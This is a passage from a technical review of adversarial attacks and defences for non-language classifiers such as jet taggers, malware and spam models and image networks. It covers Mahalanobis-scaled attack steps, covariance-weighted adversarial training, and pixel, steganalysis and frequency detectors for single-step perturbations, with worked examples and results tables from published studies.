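The perturbation budgets support this suggestion. Stein and colleagues' FGSM attack at 0.05 standard deviations per feature stayed within the usual disagreement between simulation and data. For a jet with 210 features, errors of that size would have a total length of about 0.7 in standardised units, some 70 times the length of the NGM step used in training. Real errors don't follow the gradient, so they have less effect than their length suggests, but training with such a short step gives no assurance about the loss that far away. De Moor proposes choosing ε to match the likely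 errors in important features such as impact parameters, and using a new loss function. This would probably sacrifice some performance on simulated jets, which the existing procedure does not allow.

Attacks of this type can't reproduce some simulation errors. If the simulation models the particle shower incorrectly, real jets may contain different numbers and kinds of particles, and small changes to existing features can't add or remove a particle. De Moor accepts that calibration will therefore remain necessary.

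CMS has since put the tagger into regular use. Sarkar (2024), in *Run 3 performance and advances in heavy-flavor jet tagging in CMS*, presents UParT's performance in simulation but uses ParticleNet to illustrate the comparison with recorded data. Data and simulation disagreed noticeably at low ParticleNet scores, and scale factors reduced the disagreement. Sarkar (2025), in *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS*, describes UParT as the experiment's tagger for analysing recorded collisions, and *Physics Objects in CMS Run 3* (2026) reports that CMS has successfully commissioned its new taggers. This means that UParT works on real collisions, but measuring how much R-NGM contributes would require scale factors for both of De Moor's UParT networks, the one trained with attacks and the one trained without.

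## Attack steps measured by the correlations in the data

Neither NGM nor R-NGM uses the correlations in the data. An attacker can derive a step that does with the same first-order argument that gives the sign step and the normed-gradient step. The only change is to measure the perturbation's size against the data's covariance matrix.

### Covariance and Mahalanobis length

The covariance of two features is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of features, with each feature's variance on the diagonal. If every variance is 1, the covariances are correlation coefficients.

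The Mahalanobis length of a perturbation δ is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. Σ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, and the data are uncorrelated along these directions. The Mahalanobis length is the Euclidean length of δ after dividing its component along each eigenvector by the data's standard deviation in that direction.

Suppose two features each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The data have variance 1.9 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.1 along (1, −1). The perturbations (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) have the same Euclidean length, but their Mahalanobis lengths are 0.103 and 0.447, because the second moves two positively correlated features in opposite directions.

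Changing the units of the data doesn't change a perturbation's Mahalanobis length, because the data's spread changes by the same factor as the perturbation. Using this length therefore removes the scale problem that R-NGM has when its inputs have different units.

### The best step under a Mahalanobis budget

The attacker wants to maximise the first-order gain g·δ while the Mahalanobis length stays within ε. Let u = Σ^(−1/2)δ. The budget then becomes ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, and the gain becomes (Σ^(1/2)g)·u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best u points along Σ^(1/2)g. Converting back to δ gives the covariance step,

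δ = εΣg/√(gᵀΣg), with gain ε√(gᵀΣg).

If we treat g·x as a score for each input, √(gᵀΣg) is the standard deviation of that score over the data, and component i of Σg is the covariance between feature i and the score. The step can therefore change a feature whose own gradient is zero, provided that feature is correlated with others that have nonzero gradients. For normally distributed data, the covariance step is the average difference between two inputs whose scores lie ε standard deviations apart.

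If the features are uncorrelated, Σg has components σᵢ²gᵢ, so the covariance step is simply the steepest step in standardised units.

The attacker needs Σ but not its inverse. For a table with 2,381 features, Σ has 5.7 million entries, which is easy to store. For a colour photograph with 150,528 features, Σ has about 22.7 billion. This may be one reason work on data covariance has concentrated on tables.

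### Two correlated features

Take the two features above and suppose they describe two equally common classes with normal distributions, the same covariance matrix, and means that differ by (1, 0.5). The most accurate classifier is linear, with gradient

g = Σ⁻¹(1, 0.5) = (2.895, −2.105).

The second component is negative even though the second feature is higher on average in the second class. When the first feature is 1 higher, the second is normally 0.9 higher, but the class means of the second feature differ by only 0.5. For a given value of the first feature, a low second feature is therefore evidence for the second class.

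| Step | Perturbation | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis length | First-order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step | (0.100, −0.100) | 0.141 | 0.447 | 0.500 |
| Normed-gradient step | (0.114, −0.083) | 0.141 | 0.442 | 0.506 |
| Covariance step | (0.126, 0.063) | 0.141 | 0.172 | 0.233 |
| Covariance step, lengthened | (0.330, 0.165) | 0.368 | 0.447 | 0.607 |

The sign step here points along the direction in which the data vary least, so no perturbation of the same Euclidean length has a larger Mahalanobis length. The normed-gradient step's Mahalanobis length is only slightly smaller, at 0.442 instead of 0.447. Keeping the gradient's proportions does not by itself account for correlations, because the gradient of an accurate classifier contains the factor Σ⁻¹, which magnifies the directions in which the data vary little.

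The covariance step multiplies the gradient by Σ, which cancels the gradient's Σ⁻¹ factor and leaves (1, 0.5), the direction from one class mean to the other. At equal Mahalanobis length, it gains about a fifth more than the other two steps. However, its Euclidean length is 2.6 times that of the sign step, and it moves the first feature by a third of a standard deviation, so a check on single-feature histograms would be more likely to catch it.

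These numbers depend on the classifier. If the gradient pointed along (1, 1), all three steps would have the same direction.

### Training on malware, credit and spam data

Erdemir and colleagues brought the Mahalanobis length into adversarial training on tabular data. They trained networks on perturbations that satisfy ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where the defender chooses the matrix Ω. With the identity matrix, this is an ordinary L2 budget, which they call uniform. They compared it with five alternatives:

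- **Mahalanobis, all data:** ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹, with Σ estimated from the whole training set.
- **Mahalanobis, target class:** the same, but with Σ estimated only from the class the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files.
- **Pearson:** a diagonal Ω that lets a feature move further if it correlates more strongly with the label.
- **Shapley:** a diagonal Ω that lets a feature move further if it contributes more to the network's output, as measured by Shapley values.
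- **Mask:** perturbations only in the features that known attacks can change.

(The paper sets Ω = Uᵀ with UᵀU = Σ⁻¹. This gives the Mahalanobis length if U is symmetric, but not in general.)

#### How the training attack uses Ω

Training uses a multi-step PGD attack. Each step adds α·g/‖g‖₂ to the perturbation δ, as in ordinary L2 training, although the steepest step under a Mahalanobis budget follows Σg rather than g. If ‖Ωδ‖₂ then exceeds ε, the algorithm multiplies δ by ε/‖Ωδ‖₂, which shortens it without changing its direction. Moving δ to the nearest point within the budget would usually change its direction too.

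The first step therefore points along the gradient for any Ω. Later steps depend on Ω only because the rescaling changes where the network computes the next gradient and how much weight the earlier steps get. In the two-feature example, a gradient step rescaled to a Mahalanobis length of 0.447 gains 0.512, while the covariance step gains 0.607.

The main effect of a Mahalanobis Ω is thus on length. An input gets a long perturbation if its gradient lies along directions in which the data vary widely and a short one otherwise. The mask is the only alternative that directly changes the direction. (It must act on the perturbation itself, because zeros in Ω would let the masked features move without limit.)

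#### Data and attacks

The malware data came from EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training samples, each described by 2,381 features extracted from a Windows program. Erdemir and colleagues tested the networks on 9,000 altered malware files. Some came from a greedy attack that adds bytes until a known model's malware score drops far enough. Others had a new section containing 10,000 bytes of a constant value, or text from a Microsoft licence agreement. These attacks change real programs while keeping them working, so they are a more realistic test than changing the extracted features directly.

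The credit data describe 1,000 German loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks. LowProFool, an attack designed to make inconspicuous changes to tabular data, produced 155 adversarial applications. The spam data contain 31 features of Twitter accounts, and the attack used on them follows a simple local model of the classifier.

During training, they perturbed only examples from the malicious class (malware, bad risks or spammers), and only 90% of those. They compared the methods at several budgets, choosing ε so that the perturbations had about the same average Euclidean length, but the table gives each method's result at its own best budget. Its figures are defence success rates, meaning the percentage of adversarial examples that the network still assigned to the malicious class.

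| Training perturbations | Malware | Credit risk | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 60.0 | 17.5 |
| Uniform | 90.2 | 70.6 | 89.6 |
| Pearson | 90.5 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| Shapley | 90.5 | 71.3 | 91.4 |
| Mahalanobis, all data | 90.5 | 71.0 | 93.3 |
| Mahalanobis, target class | 90.9 | 71.0 | 92.5 |
| Mask | 95.8 | not tested | not tested |

The differences can be larger at equal average length. On spam at a length of 0.3, the rate was 58.3% for uniform training and 69.4% for Mahalanobis training on all data. Erdemir and colleagues state that the non-uniform methods did better than uniform training at every length, but in their spam results at 0.7, the rate was 89.1% for the target-class version and 89.6% for uniform training.

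When each method uses its best budget, Mahalanobis training leads uniform training by less than one point on malware and by 3.7 points on spam. Its 0.7-point lead on credit is hardly evidence, because it amounts to about one applicant out of 155. The networks also classified only 64 to 70% of unmodified applications correctly, while labeling every applicant a good risk would be correct for 70% of the dataset.

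The target-class version had a clearer advantage in a separate test on PDF malware. Against EvadeML, which adds, removes and swaps objects in the file, it reached 92.9%, compared with 87.4% for uniform training and 11.1% for ordinary training.

Correlations between features probably do not explain these gains, because the Pearson and Shapley versions did about as well as the Mahalanobis versions without using any information about which features vary together. Only the mask had a large lead on the Windows data. It turns the perturbation towards the features that attackers can change, but it also uses knowledge of the test attacks that a defender may not have.

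#### Resistance to ordinary attacks

The target-class version also resisted attacks that do not account for correlations. At an average training length of 1, it withstood 81.3% of FGSM examples on the spam data with ε = 0.5, compared with 40.2% for uniform training.

Erdemir and colleagues also trained a network, Combo, on perturbations that had to satisfy both the Mahalanobis limit and the ordinary L2 limit. At a training length of 0.3, and under a PGD attack with ε = 0.5, the defence rates were 30.5% for uniform training, 47.9% for Combo and 61.8% for the target-class version. Enforcing the L2 limit thus removed 44% of the target-class version's gain over uniform training. Some of that gain seems to come from training on a few perturbations that are much longer than the average, which fits the way the algorithm uses Ω.

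A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given budget can change the network's answer. The uniform and Mahalanobis budgets allow different sets of perturbations, so the Mahalanobis budget may be easier to certify against, which could explain why the uniformly trained spam network's certification success rate was 34.7% with the uniform budget and 80.2% with the Mahalanobis budget at the same ε. Comparing two networks under the same budget is fairer. The target-class network scored 43.0% under the uniform budget, about 8 points more than the uniformly trained network, and 81.3% under the Mahalanobis budget, about 1 point more.

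### Whether the perturbed input looks real

Erdemir and colleagues also offer a theorem to show that a small Mahalanobis length makes adversarial examples realistic. They call an example γ-consistent if its probability density is at least γ under a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ. The theorem relates γ to the budget through

√(2C − 2 log γ) ≤ ε, where C = −log((2π)^(d/2)|Σ|^(1/2)).

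The proof evaluates the density at δ, although the adversarial example is x + δ. It therefore shows that a short perturbation would be a likely data point if it were itself an input. An unperturbed input (δ = 0) gets the highest possible score under this argument, however strange the input is.

The density of the actual example depends on where x lies. Relative to a class mean μ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of x + δ is

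(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + 2(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹δ + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

If x comes from that class and δ is the same for every input, the middle term averages to zero and the average log-density falls by exactly ½δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. A version of the claim therefore holds for linear classifiers, where every input of a class gets the same perturbation. It does not cover a malware file that the attacker wants to pass off as harmless, because x then comes from a different distribution, and its starting distance from the harmless files may matter much more than δ.

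Erdemir and colleagues compared 1,660 spam examples from each method and found an average δᵀΣ⁻¹δ of 1.28 for the target-class version and 2.1 for uniform perturbations. Since the target-class version limits this quantity, the comparison confirms that the algorithm works as designed but provides little evidence that the examples are realistic. Their two-dimensional map of the data, where the target-class examples lie closer to legitimate accounts, is more independent evidence.

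Covariance also does not capture exact rules that relate features. The spam features include the number of accounts a user follows, the number of followers, and the ratio of the two. A perturbation with a small Mahalanobis length can still leave a ratio that does not match the two counts, which a simple check would detect.

### Why low-variance directions attract attacks

The two-feature example suggests that a Euclidean budget steers attacks towards directions in which the data vary little. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) proves this for models that estimate how probable an input is. If the data follow a normal distribution and the input lies at the mean, the L2 perturbation that lowers its likelihood most points along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest variance. The paper also reports an attack on GLOW, a deep generative model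 trained on CIFAR-10, that raised the negative log-likelihood of a frog picture from 1.6 to 150 with a perturbation of at most 8 pixel levels.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, described the effect as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker uses Euclidean length, while a model fitted to normally distributed data responds to Mahalanobis length. In their setting, two classes have means μ and −μ and share the covariance matrix Σ. The attacker raises the model's negative log-likelihood but pays a penalty, with weight C, for the length of the perturbation. The expected rise in loss is

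tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d,

up to a constant factor. For a fixed total variance, it is smallest when the data vary equally in every direction. (The theorem prints the penalty as C‖δ‖₂, but the formula follows only if the length is squared.)

Along an eigenvector with variance s, the attacker multiplies the input's distance from its class mean by Cs/(Cs − 1). With C = 20 and the example's variances of 1.9 and 0.1, the factors are 1.03 and 2. The expected rise in loss is 3.05, almost all of it from the low-variance direction. If both variances were 1, the expected rise would be 0.22.

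The theorem concerns likelihood rather than wrong answers. Its attacker makes an input less typical of its own class, which need not bring it closer to the other class. The link to classification comes from the second theorem, which describes what adversarial training learns. For small enough budgets, the training finds the correct means but replaces Σ with

Σᵣ = ½Σ + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + ¼Σ²),

where λ falls as the budget grows. The added terms make the learned distribution rounder, so the classifier relies less on low-variance directions.

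In the two-feature problem with, for example, λ = 10, the learned variances are 2.10 and 0.26 instead of 1.9 and 0.1. The table compares the resulting classifier with the most accurate one and with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each input to the class with the closer mean. The last column gives the Euclidean length of the shortest perturbation that moves an input from its class mean to the boundary.

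| Classifier | Gradient | Error rate | Angle to the difference in means | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | (1, 0.5) | 33.5% | 0° | 0.559 |
| Adversarially trained, λ = 10 | (1.313, −0.597) | 26.8% | 51° | 0.352 |
| Most accurate | (2.895, −2.105) | 24.9% | 63° | 0.257 |

Adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points here and makes the necessary perturbation 37% longer. It also turns the gradient towards the difference in means. Ilyas and colleagues prove that this alignment improves for the worst-case choice of means, and offer it as the reason the gradients of robust image classifiers look more meaningful to people.

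### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin had reached a similar view using geometry in 2016. They measure the strength of a linear classifier's adversarial examples by how far the classifier departs from the nearest-centroid classifier. To do so, they reflect one class mean through the linear classifier's boundary. The strength is zero if the reflected mean lands on the other class mean, and it approaches 90 degrees if the mean hardly moves. When the boundary passes midway between the means, the strength is the angle in the table above.

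A decision boundary can tilt a long way and still classify most inputs the same way. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another, and the boundary tilts from 9 to 81 degrees along the second direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate that only 0.2% of inputs change class, so test accuracy would barely change. For almost all the other inputs, the distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of roughly cos 81°/cos 9°. This makes the boundary about 6.3 times closer, so an attacker would need a perturbation less than a sixth as large as before.

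Some tilting improves accuracy. In the table, moving from the nearest-centroid classifier to the most accurate one cuts the error rate from 33.5% to 24.9% but also halves the distance to the boundary. Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial examples that come with such gains type 1. Type 2 examples come from tilting the boundary further than the best accuracy requires. They attribute these to overfitting and report that stronger regularisation removes them in linear support vector machines.

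Ilyas and colleagues dispute how much of the problem is overfitting. They trained a network only on adversarial CIFAR-10 images labelled with the wrong classes. It classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong answers, so the network must have learned from the perturbations. A tilt that only fitted noise would not help on new images, so at least part of the tilt must be type 1.

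Replies to this work narrowed its claim. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a network could learn nothing useful, so some adversarial examples have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. Gabriel Goh examined an easier version of the experiment, in which the wrong labels were random and accuracy was 63.3%, and found that ordinary visible features could explain a small part of that accuracy. His objection does not apply to the 43.7% result, because the visible features in that version lead to the wrong class.

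*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions, which would keep the gradient, and so the perturbation, within the range of realistic images. The paper found that training on stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to that range. In the Gaussian model, adversarial training only partly removes the tilt, reducing the angle from 63 to 51 degrees.

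### A defence built for the wrong metric

Rounding off the covariance helps against a Euclidean attacker, but other attackers may measure perturbation size differently. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) shows that, with unlimited data, gradient descent stopped at the right moment comes within a factor of 1.69 of the lowest possible risk under any Euclidean attack. Under a Mahalanobis attack, which measures a perturbation δ by √(δᵀBδ), its risk can exceed the lowest possible risk by an arbitrarily large factor.

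The counterexample has two uncorrelated features with variance 1. The attack matrix B has 1/m and m on its diagonal, and the true weights are (1/√m, 1). For m = 100 and a budget of 1, the attacker can move the first feature by up to 10 and the second by up to 0.1. The first feature has a weight of only 0.1, so dropping it reduces accuracy only slightly and removes most of the attack's effect. The model with weights (0, 1) has a mean squared error of 0.036 under attack. Gradient descent grows both weights at the same rate instead of dropping the first, so its error under attack never falls below 0.91.

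Scetbon and Dohmatob fix this by multiplying the data by B^(1/2) before running gradient descent, which gives each feature its own learning rate. The factor of 1.69 then holds for Mahalanobis attacks too. Erdemir and colleagues instead leave the gradient step unchanged and rescale the perturbation afterwards. The regression result doesn't apply to their networks, but it gives a reason to test an attack that follows Σg.

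### Measuring the change in the output

Another group of methods replaces the data's covariance with a matrix that describes the network. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, look for the perturbation of a given Euclidean length that changes the network's class probabilities most. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small δ this is about ½δᵀGδ, where

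G = p₁g₁g₁ᵀ + … + p_kg_kg_kᵀ

is the Fisher information matrix, pᵢ is the probability of class i, and gᵢ is the gradient of −log pᵢ. The best δ is the eigenvector of G with the largest eigenvalue, pointed whichever way raises the loss.

The one-step spectral attack finds this eigenvector without storing G. It starts with a random vector δ, then repeatedly replaces δ with the probability-weighted average of (gᵢ·δ)gᵢ over the classes and rescales it. The attack is called "one-step" because it then moves the image once, although it needs gradients for many classes. On ImageNet, it took about 48 seconds per image, or 3 seconds with a random sample of the classes.

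With only two classes, g₁ and g₂ lie on the same line, and the attack is identical to the normed-gradient step. With more classes, its direction can differ from that step, and the gains were modest. The average perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 2.11 to 1.80 on MNIST, from 1.11 to 1.06 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.48 to 0.47 on ImageNet. The attack may do better because the top eigenvector can concentrate on one of the incorrect classes, whereas the ordinary loss gradient averages over them.

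Zhao and colleagues also found an asymmetry in transfer on MNIST. Perturbations from ordinary networks fooled adversarially trained ones 22.5% of the time, while those from adversarially trained networks fooled ordinary ones 80.5% of the time. They did not explain the difference. The two-feature example has the same asymmetry. A step of length 0.56 along the difference in means takes an input from its class mean to the boundary of all three classifiers in the earlier table. A step of the same length along the most accurate classifier's gradient produces only 46% of the change in the nearest-centroid classifier's score needed to reach its boundary. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks may transfer well because they follow real differences between the classes.

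*Improving Flat Maxima with Natural Gradient for Better Adversarial Transferability* (January 2026) proposes a transfer attack that reverses the role of the Fisher matrix G. It builds on the finding that adversarial examples transfer better when the loss stays high all around them. At each of ten steps, the attack looks for a nearby image with a low loss and uses the gradient there as well as at the current image. It limits this search by the change in the network's output, measured with G, so the search direction is G⁻¹g. This is the covariance step with G⁻¹ in place of Σ.

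Inverting the full matrix would be slow, so the attack keeps only its diagonal, estimated as the average of gᵢ² over several source models. With a single model, the search would move each pixel in proportion to 1/gᵢ, so the pixels with the smallest gradients would move furthest. The attack still updates the image with a sign step and momentum. With four source models and a budget of 16/255, the attack fooled the vision transformer Swin-Base on 74.8% of images, compared with 33.9% for the plain momentum attack. On CIFAR-10, the diagonal version averaged 92.3% and the full matrix 93.5%, but the full matrix took 77.6 seconds per iteration, compared with 4.45 for the diagonal. Since the diagonal leaves out every relation between pixels, those relations added little to this attack.

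## Detecting single-step perturbations in images

A detector normally receives only the attacked image, so it cannot subtract the original and look for changes of exactly ε. It has to rely on some regularity of ordinary images that the perturbation disturbs. The step's shape and size both affect how easy the disturbance is to detect, and most published comparisons change both at once.

### Traces in the pixels

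A sign step changes every pixel value by exactly ε, except values with a zero gradient and values so close to black or white that clipping reduces the change. On MNIST, a detector can sometimes find this pattern without the original image, because most pixels of a clean digit are exactly 0. A positive step raises these pixels to ε, while clipping keeps those with a negative step at 0, so the attacked digit's histogram has a spike at ε. A photograph's values already cover much of the range, so its histogram rarely reveals the step this way.

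A normed-gradient step makes many tiny changes and a few large ones. If the gradient's components followed a Laplace distribution, half of the values would move by less than 0.49 times the root-mean-square change, and one in a hundred by more than 3.3 times the root-mean-square change.

Some attacks fall between the two. *A Spatially Distributed Perturbation Strategy with Smoothed Gradient Sign Method* (2026) replaces sign(g) with tanh(ωg) for a constant ω. With ω = 5, gradients of 0.05 and 0.2 give changes proportional to 0.245 and 0.762. The changes are nearly proportional to the gradient when ω is small and approach the sign step as ω grows. The attack also allows larger changes in the parts of the picture that matter most to the network, so a test for one fixed size of change would not suit it.

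### What rounding removes

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the original value was a whole number, saving the attacked image erases any change smaller than half a level.

For a 224 × 224 colour photograph with values scaled from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 gives a root-mean-square change of 0.5/√150,528 = 0.0013, or about a third of an 8-bit level. If the entries of a normed-gradient step are roughly Gaussian, a change survives rounding only if it is more than 1.52 standard deviations from zero. About 13% of the changes are that large, and nearly all of these become changes of exactly one level.

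The attack loses less than that figure suggests, because the surviving values have the largest gradients and rounding usually moves them further. The saved step keeps about 76% of its first-order gain, and its Euclidean length grows slightly, to 0.54.

A sign step of length 0.5 moves every value by a third of a level, so rounding removes it entirely. The shortest full sign step that remains after rounding moves every value by one level and has a length of 1.52. In a saved photograph of this size, a normed-gradient step can therefore be much shorter than any full sign step.

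Rounding has little effect on the large sign steps used in most experiments. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reports that it rarely affects the success of FGSM at ε = 0.1 (about 25 levels) but does affect attacks that make much smaller changes. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that some iterative attacks stop just past the boundary between two classes, so rounding can push the image back to the correct side. Success rates measured on unrounded images are therefore too high for these attacks.

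### Weight on the low-variance components

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for perturbations in the directions along which ordinary images vary least. Their detector uses principal components, which are the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance matrix, ranked from the highest variance to the lowest. Let uⱼ be component j, λⱼ the variance of the training images along it, and x̄ the average training image. The whitened coefficient of an image x is

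zⱼ = uⱼ·(x − x̄)/√λⱼ.

Dividing each coefficient by √λⱼ gives it a variance of 1 over the training images, as in the Mahalanobis length. In effect, the detector examines the part of the squared Mahalanobis distance between x and the average image that comes from the low-variance directions.

The test statistic for each image is the variance of its last few hundred or few thousand coefficients (85 on MNIST). A high variance indicates an attack.

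Hendrycks and Gimpel's single-step attack used a sign step of 10 levels on the 0–255 scale, and their iterative attack used steps of 1 level. Both attacks targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, and the test included only attacked images that the network assigned to that class with a probability above 50%. The table gives the statistic's AUC, in per cent, for separating attacked images from clean ones.

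| Dataset | Coefficients in the statistic | Sign step | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs) | 10,000th to last, of 12,288 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last, of 3,072 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| MNIST | 700th to last, of 784 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Every image with a sign step lay more than ten standard deviations from the clean average, which a rough calculation makes plausible. A sign step of 10 levels also has a root-mean-square size of 10 levels across the principal components, because changing to new perpendicular directions preserves Euclidean length. If the step is spread evenly across the components, and clean images have a standard deviation of 1 level along a late component, the step shifts that component's whitened coefficient by about 10, whereas clean images typically vary by 1. Gradients also tend to favour low-variance directions, which would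 make the shift larger.

The higher AUCs for the single-step attack may be due only to the length of its perturbations, so they don't show that a single step is easier to detect than an iterative perturbation of equal length. On CIFAR-10, the sign step has a Euclidean length of up to 2.17. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an average perturbation length of 0.43, about a fifth of that, in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with the same iterative step size.

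Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to make iterative adversarial images with normal test statistics. They failed for every image on MNIST and for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They still warned that future attacks might bypass the detector completely and suggested combining several detectors.

### The reply of 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined this detector and nine others. They confirmed that attacked MNIST digits differ from clean ones in the last components, but traced the difference to how the dataset was made. Its creators centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels near the border are almost always 0. The last 74 components consist mostly of these pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so almost any change at the border is enormous in whitened units. This also explains why, in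 the 2016 paper, every MNIST digit with a sign step lay more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average.

On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They used a different attack from the one behind the 100% AUC above. They left out FGSM as too weak and used their own iterative method, usually called C&W, which searches for the shortest perturbation that works. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations had an average length of 0.169, about a thirteenth of the sign step's. That is a root-mean-square change of less than one level across 3,072 values. The detector can work well on a sign step of 10 levels and still miss perturbations this short.

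Attackers who know about the detector can defeat it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. All ten detectors failed against such attackers, although evading some on MNIST required a noticeably larger perturbation. The earlier failure to produce images with normal test statistics therefore came from the limits of that attempt. Carlini and Wagner warn that a poorly designed attack can make a detector look much more robust than it is.

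Their results also show that a detector that scores well on FGSM may do much worse on other attacks. One detector, a second neural network that reads the classifier's internal activations on CIFAR-10, recognised 99% of adversarial images from simple attacks such as FGSM. When tested on C&W images that were not designed to evade the detector, the best version they could train recognised 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

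### Borrowing from steganalysis

Steganography hides a message in a picture by changing pixel values slightly, and steganalysis looks for the changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) proposed applying such established forensic methods to adversarial images, which its authors believed nobody had tried. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial examples as "accidental steganography" in 2014.

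Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*, tested two sets of steganalysis features on 40,000 ImageNet photographs. SPAM, the smaller set, records how the difference between two neighbouring pixels depends on the two differences before it. In smooth areas these differences are usually close to zero. SPAM ignores differences larger than 3 levels in either direction, so each of the three differences can take 7 values, giving 7³ = 343 combinations. These are averaged once over the horizontal and vertical directions and once over the diagonals, giving 686 features. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) predicts each pixel from its neighbours in 45 ways and counts patterns in the prediction errors, giving 34,671 features.

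A sign step disturbs these statistics strongly. When two neighbours move in the same direction, their difference stays the same, and when they move in opposite directions, it changes by 2ε. If the signs were independent, half of all differences would change. Neighbouring gradient signs agree more often than chance, so the actual share is lower. But even at ε = 2, each affected difference changes by 4 levels, which is large in a smooth region such as sky.

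Liu and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack. The table gives each detector's percentage accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, with ε in levels.

| Features | FGSM, ε = 2 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 2 | FGSM, ε = 8 | Iterative FGSM, ε = 8 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAM | 94.6 | 94.1 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 68.7 |
| SRM | 97.7 | 96.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 89.5 |
| SRM, weighted by gradient | 98.1 | 97.1 | 99.3 | 98.8 | 92.9 |

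Single-step attacks were easier to detect, but only by at most about a point. This comparison is fairer than the 2016 one because the single-step and iterative attacks have the same limit per pixel. The iterative attack also changes values in whole levels, so its trace resembles that of a single sign step.

The last row gives more weight to pixels with large gradients, assuming that an attack is more likely to change them. That assumption does not hold for FGSM, which ignores the gradient's size. The weighting still improved accuracy slightly, so it must help for some other reason. Unlike the plain features, it also gives the detector information about the network under attack.

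A detector with 98% accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms in practice, because most images are clean. At ε = 4, SRM caught 98.2% of images attacked with FGSM and wrongly flagged 1.9% of clean ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, only about 5% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

Liu and colleagues did not test informed attackers, and they leave open whether such attackers could evade their detector. They argue that existing evasion methods do not apply directly because the detector is not a neural network. But informed attackers defeated the principal-component detector, which was not a neural network either.

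### Frequency content

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes, and high frequencies to rapid changes from one pixel to the next. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt et al., 2021) computed the strength of every wave in CIFAR-10 images and trained a simple linear classifier (logistic regression) to detect attacked images. The AUC was 99.7% for FGSM and 97.9% for PGD, both at ε = 0.03, or about 8 levels. For C&W it was 56.1%, barely better than guessing. A detector trained only on FGSM also detected PGD, with an AUC of 97.5%, so the two attacks leave similar traces. The waves' positions (their phase) were almost useless for detection.

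Harder and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks mainly affect the middle frequencies. They divided the transform's 32 positions into four bands, which gave AUCs of 53.8%, 98.0%, 98.5% and 59.0% for an iterative sign attack. Their conclusion may depend on how the positions are numbered. In their transform, positions run from 0 to 31, and for a real-valued image the second half mirrors the first, so the highest frequency is at position 16. If the bands follow that numbering, the middle two contain the highest frequencies and the outer two the lowest. The mirroring would also explain why the AUCs come in two similar pairs.

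*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) treats sign perturbations as high-frequency noise and measures them with one number, the sum of squared differences between nearby pixels relative to the sum of squared pixel values. The detector needs no training examples and no access to the network. On a photograph of peppers with ε = 16/255, FGSM raised this number to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on how accurately the detector estimated the differences. PGD raised it to between 1.9 and 2.2 times. A smooth wave with the same maximum change per pixel left it within 1% of the clean value, so the number responds to how rapidly the change varies across the image rather than to its size alone.

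PGD gave a lower value than FGSM here, even though it made the network more confident in its wrong answer. Corbino attributes this to FGSM using the full perturbation budget at every pixel, which PGD does not. The experiment covers only one image, so it gives no detection rate. Ordinary photographs differ in texture, so a clean picture of gravel could have a higher value than an attacked picture of peppers. Corbino accepts that an informed attacker could bring the value close to normal, but with a lower success rate or a larger budget.

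The frequency and steganalysis studies don't test a single normed-gradient step. The C&W attack also limits Euclidean length, and its perturbations are hard to detect, but they are much shorter than the sign steps in the same experiments. Their low detection rates are therefore only weak evidence that keeping the gradient's proportions makes a perturbation harder to detect.

### How linearly the network responds

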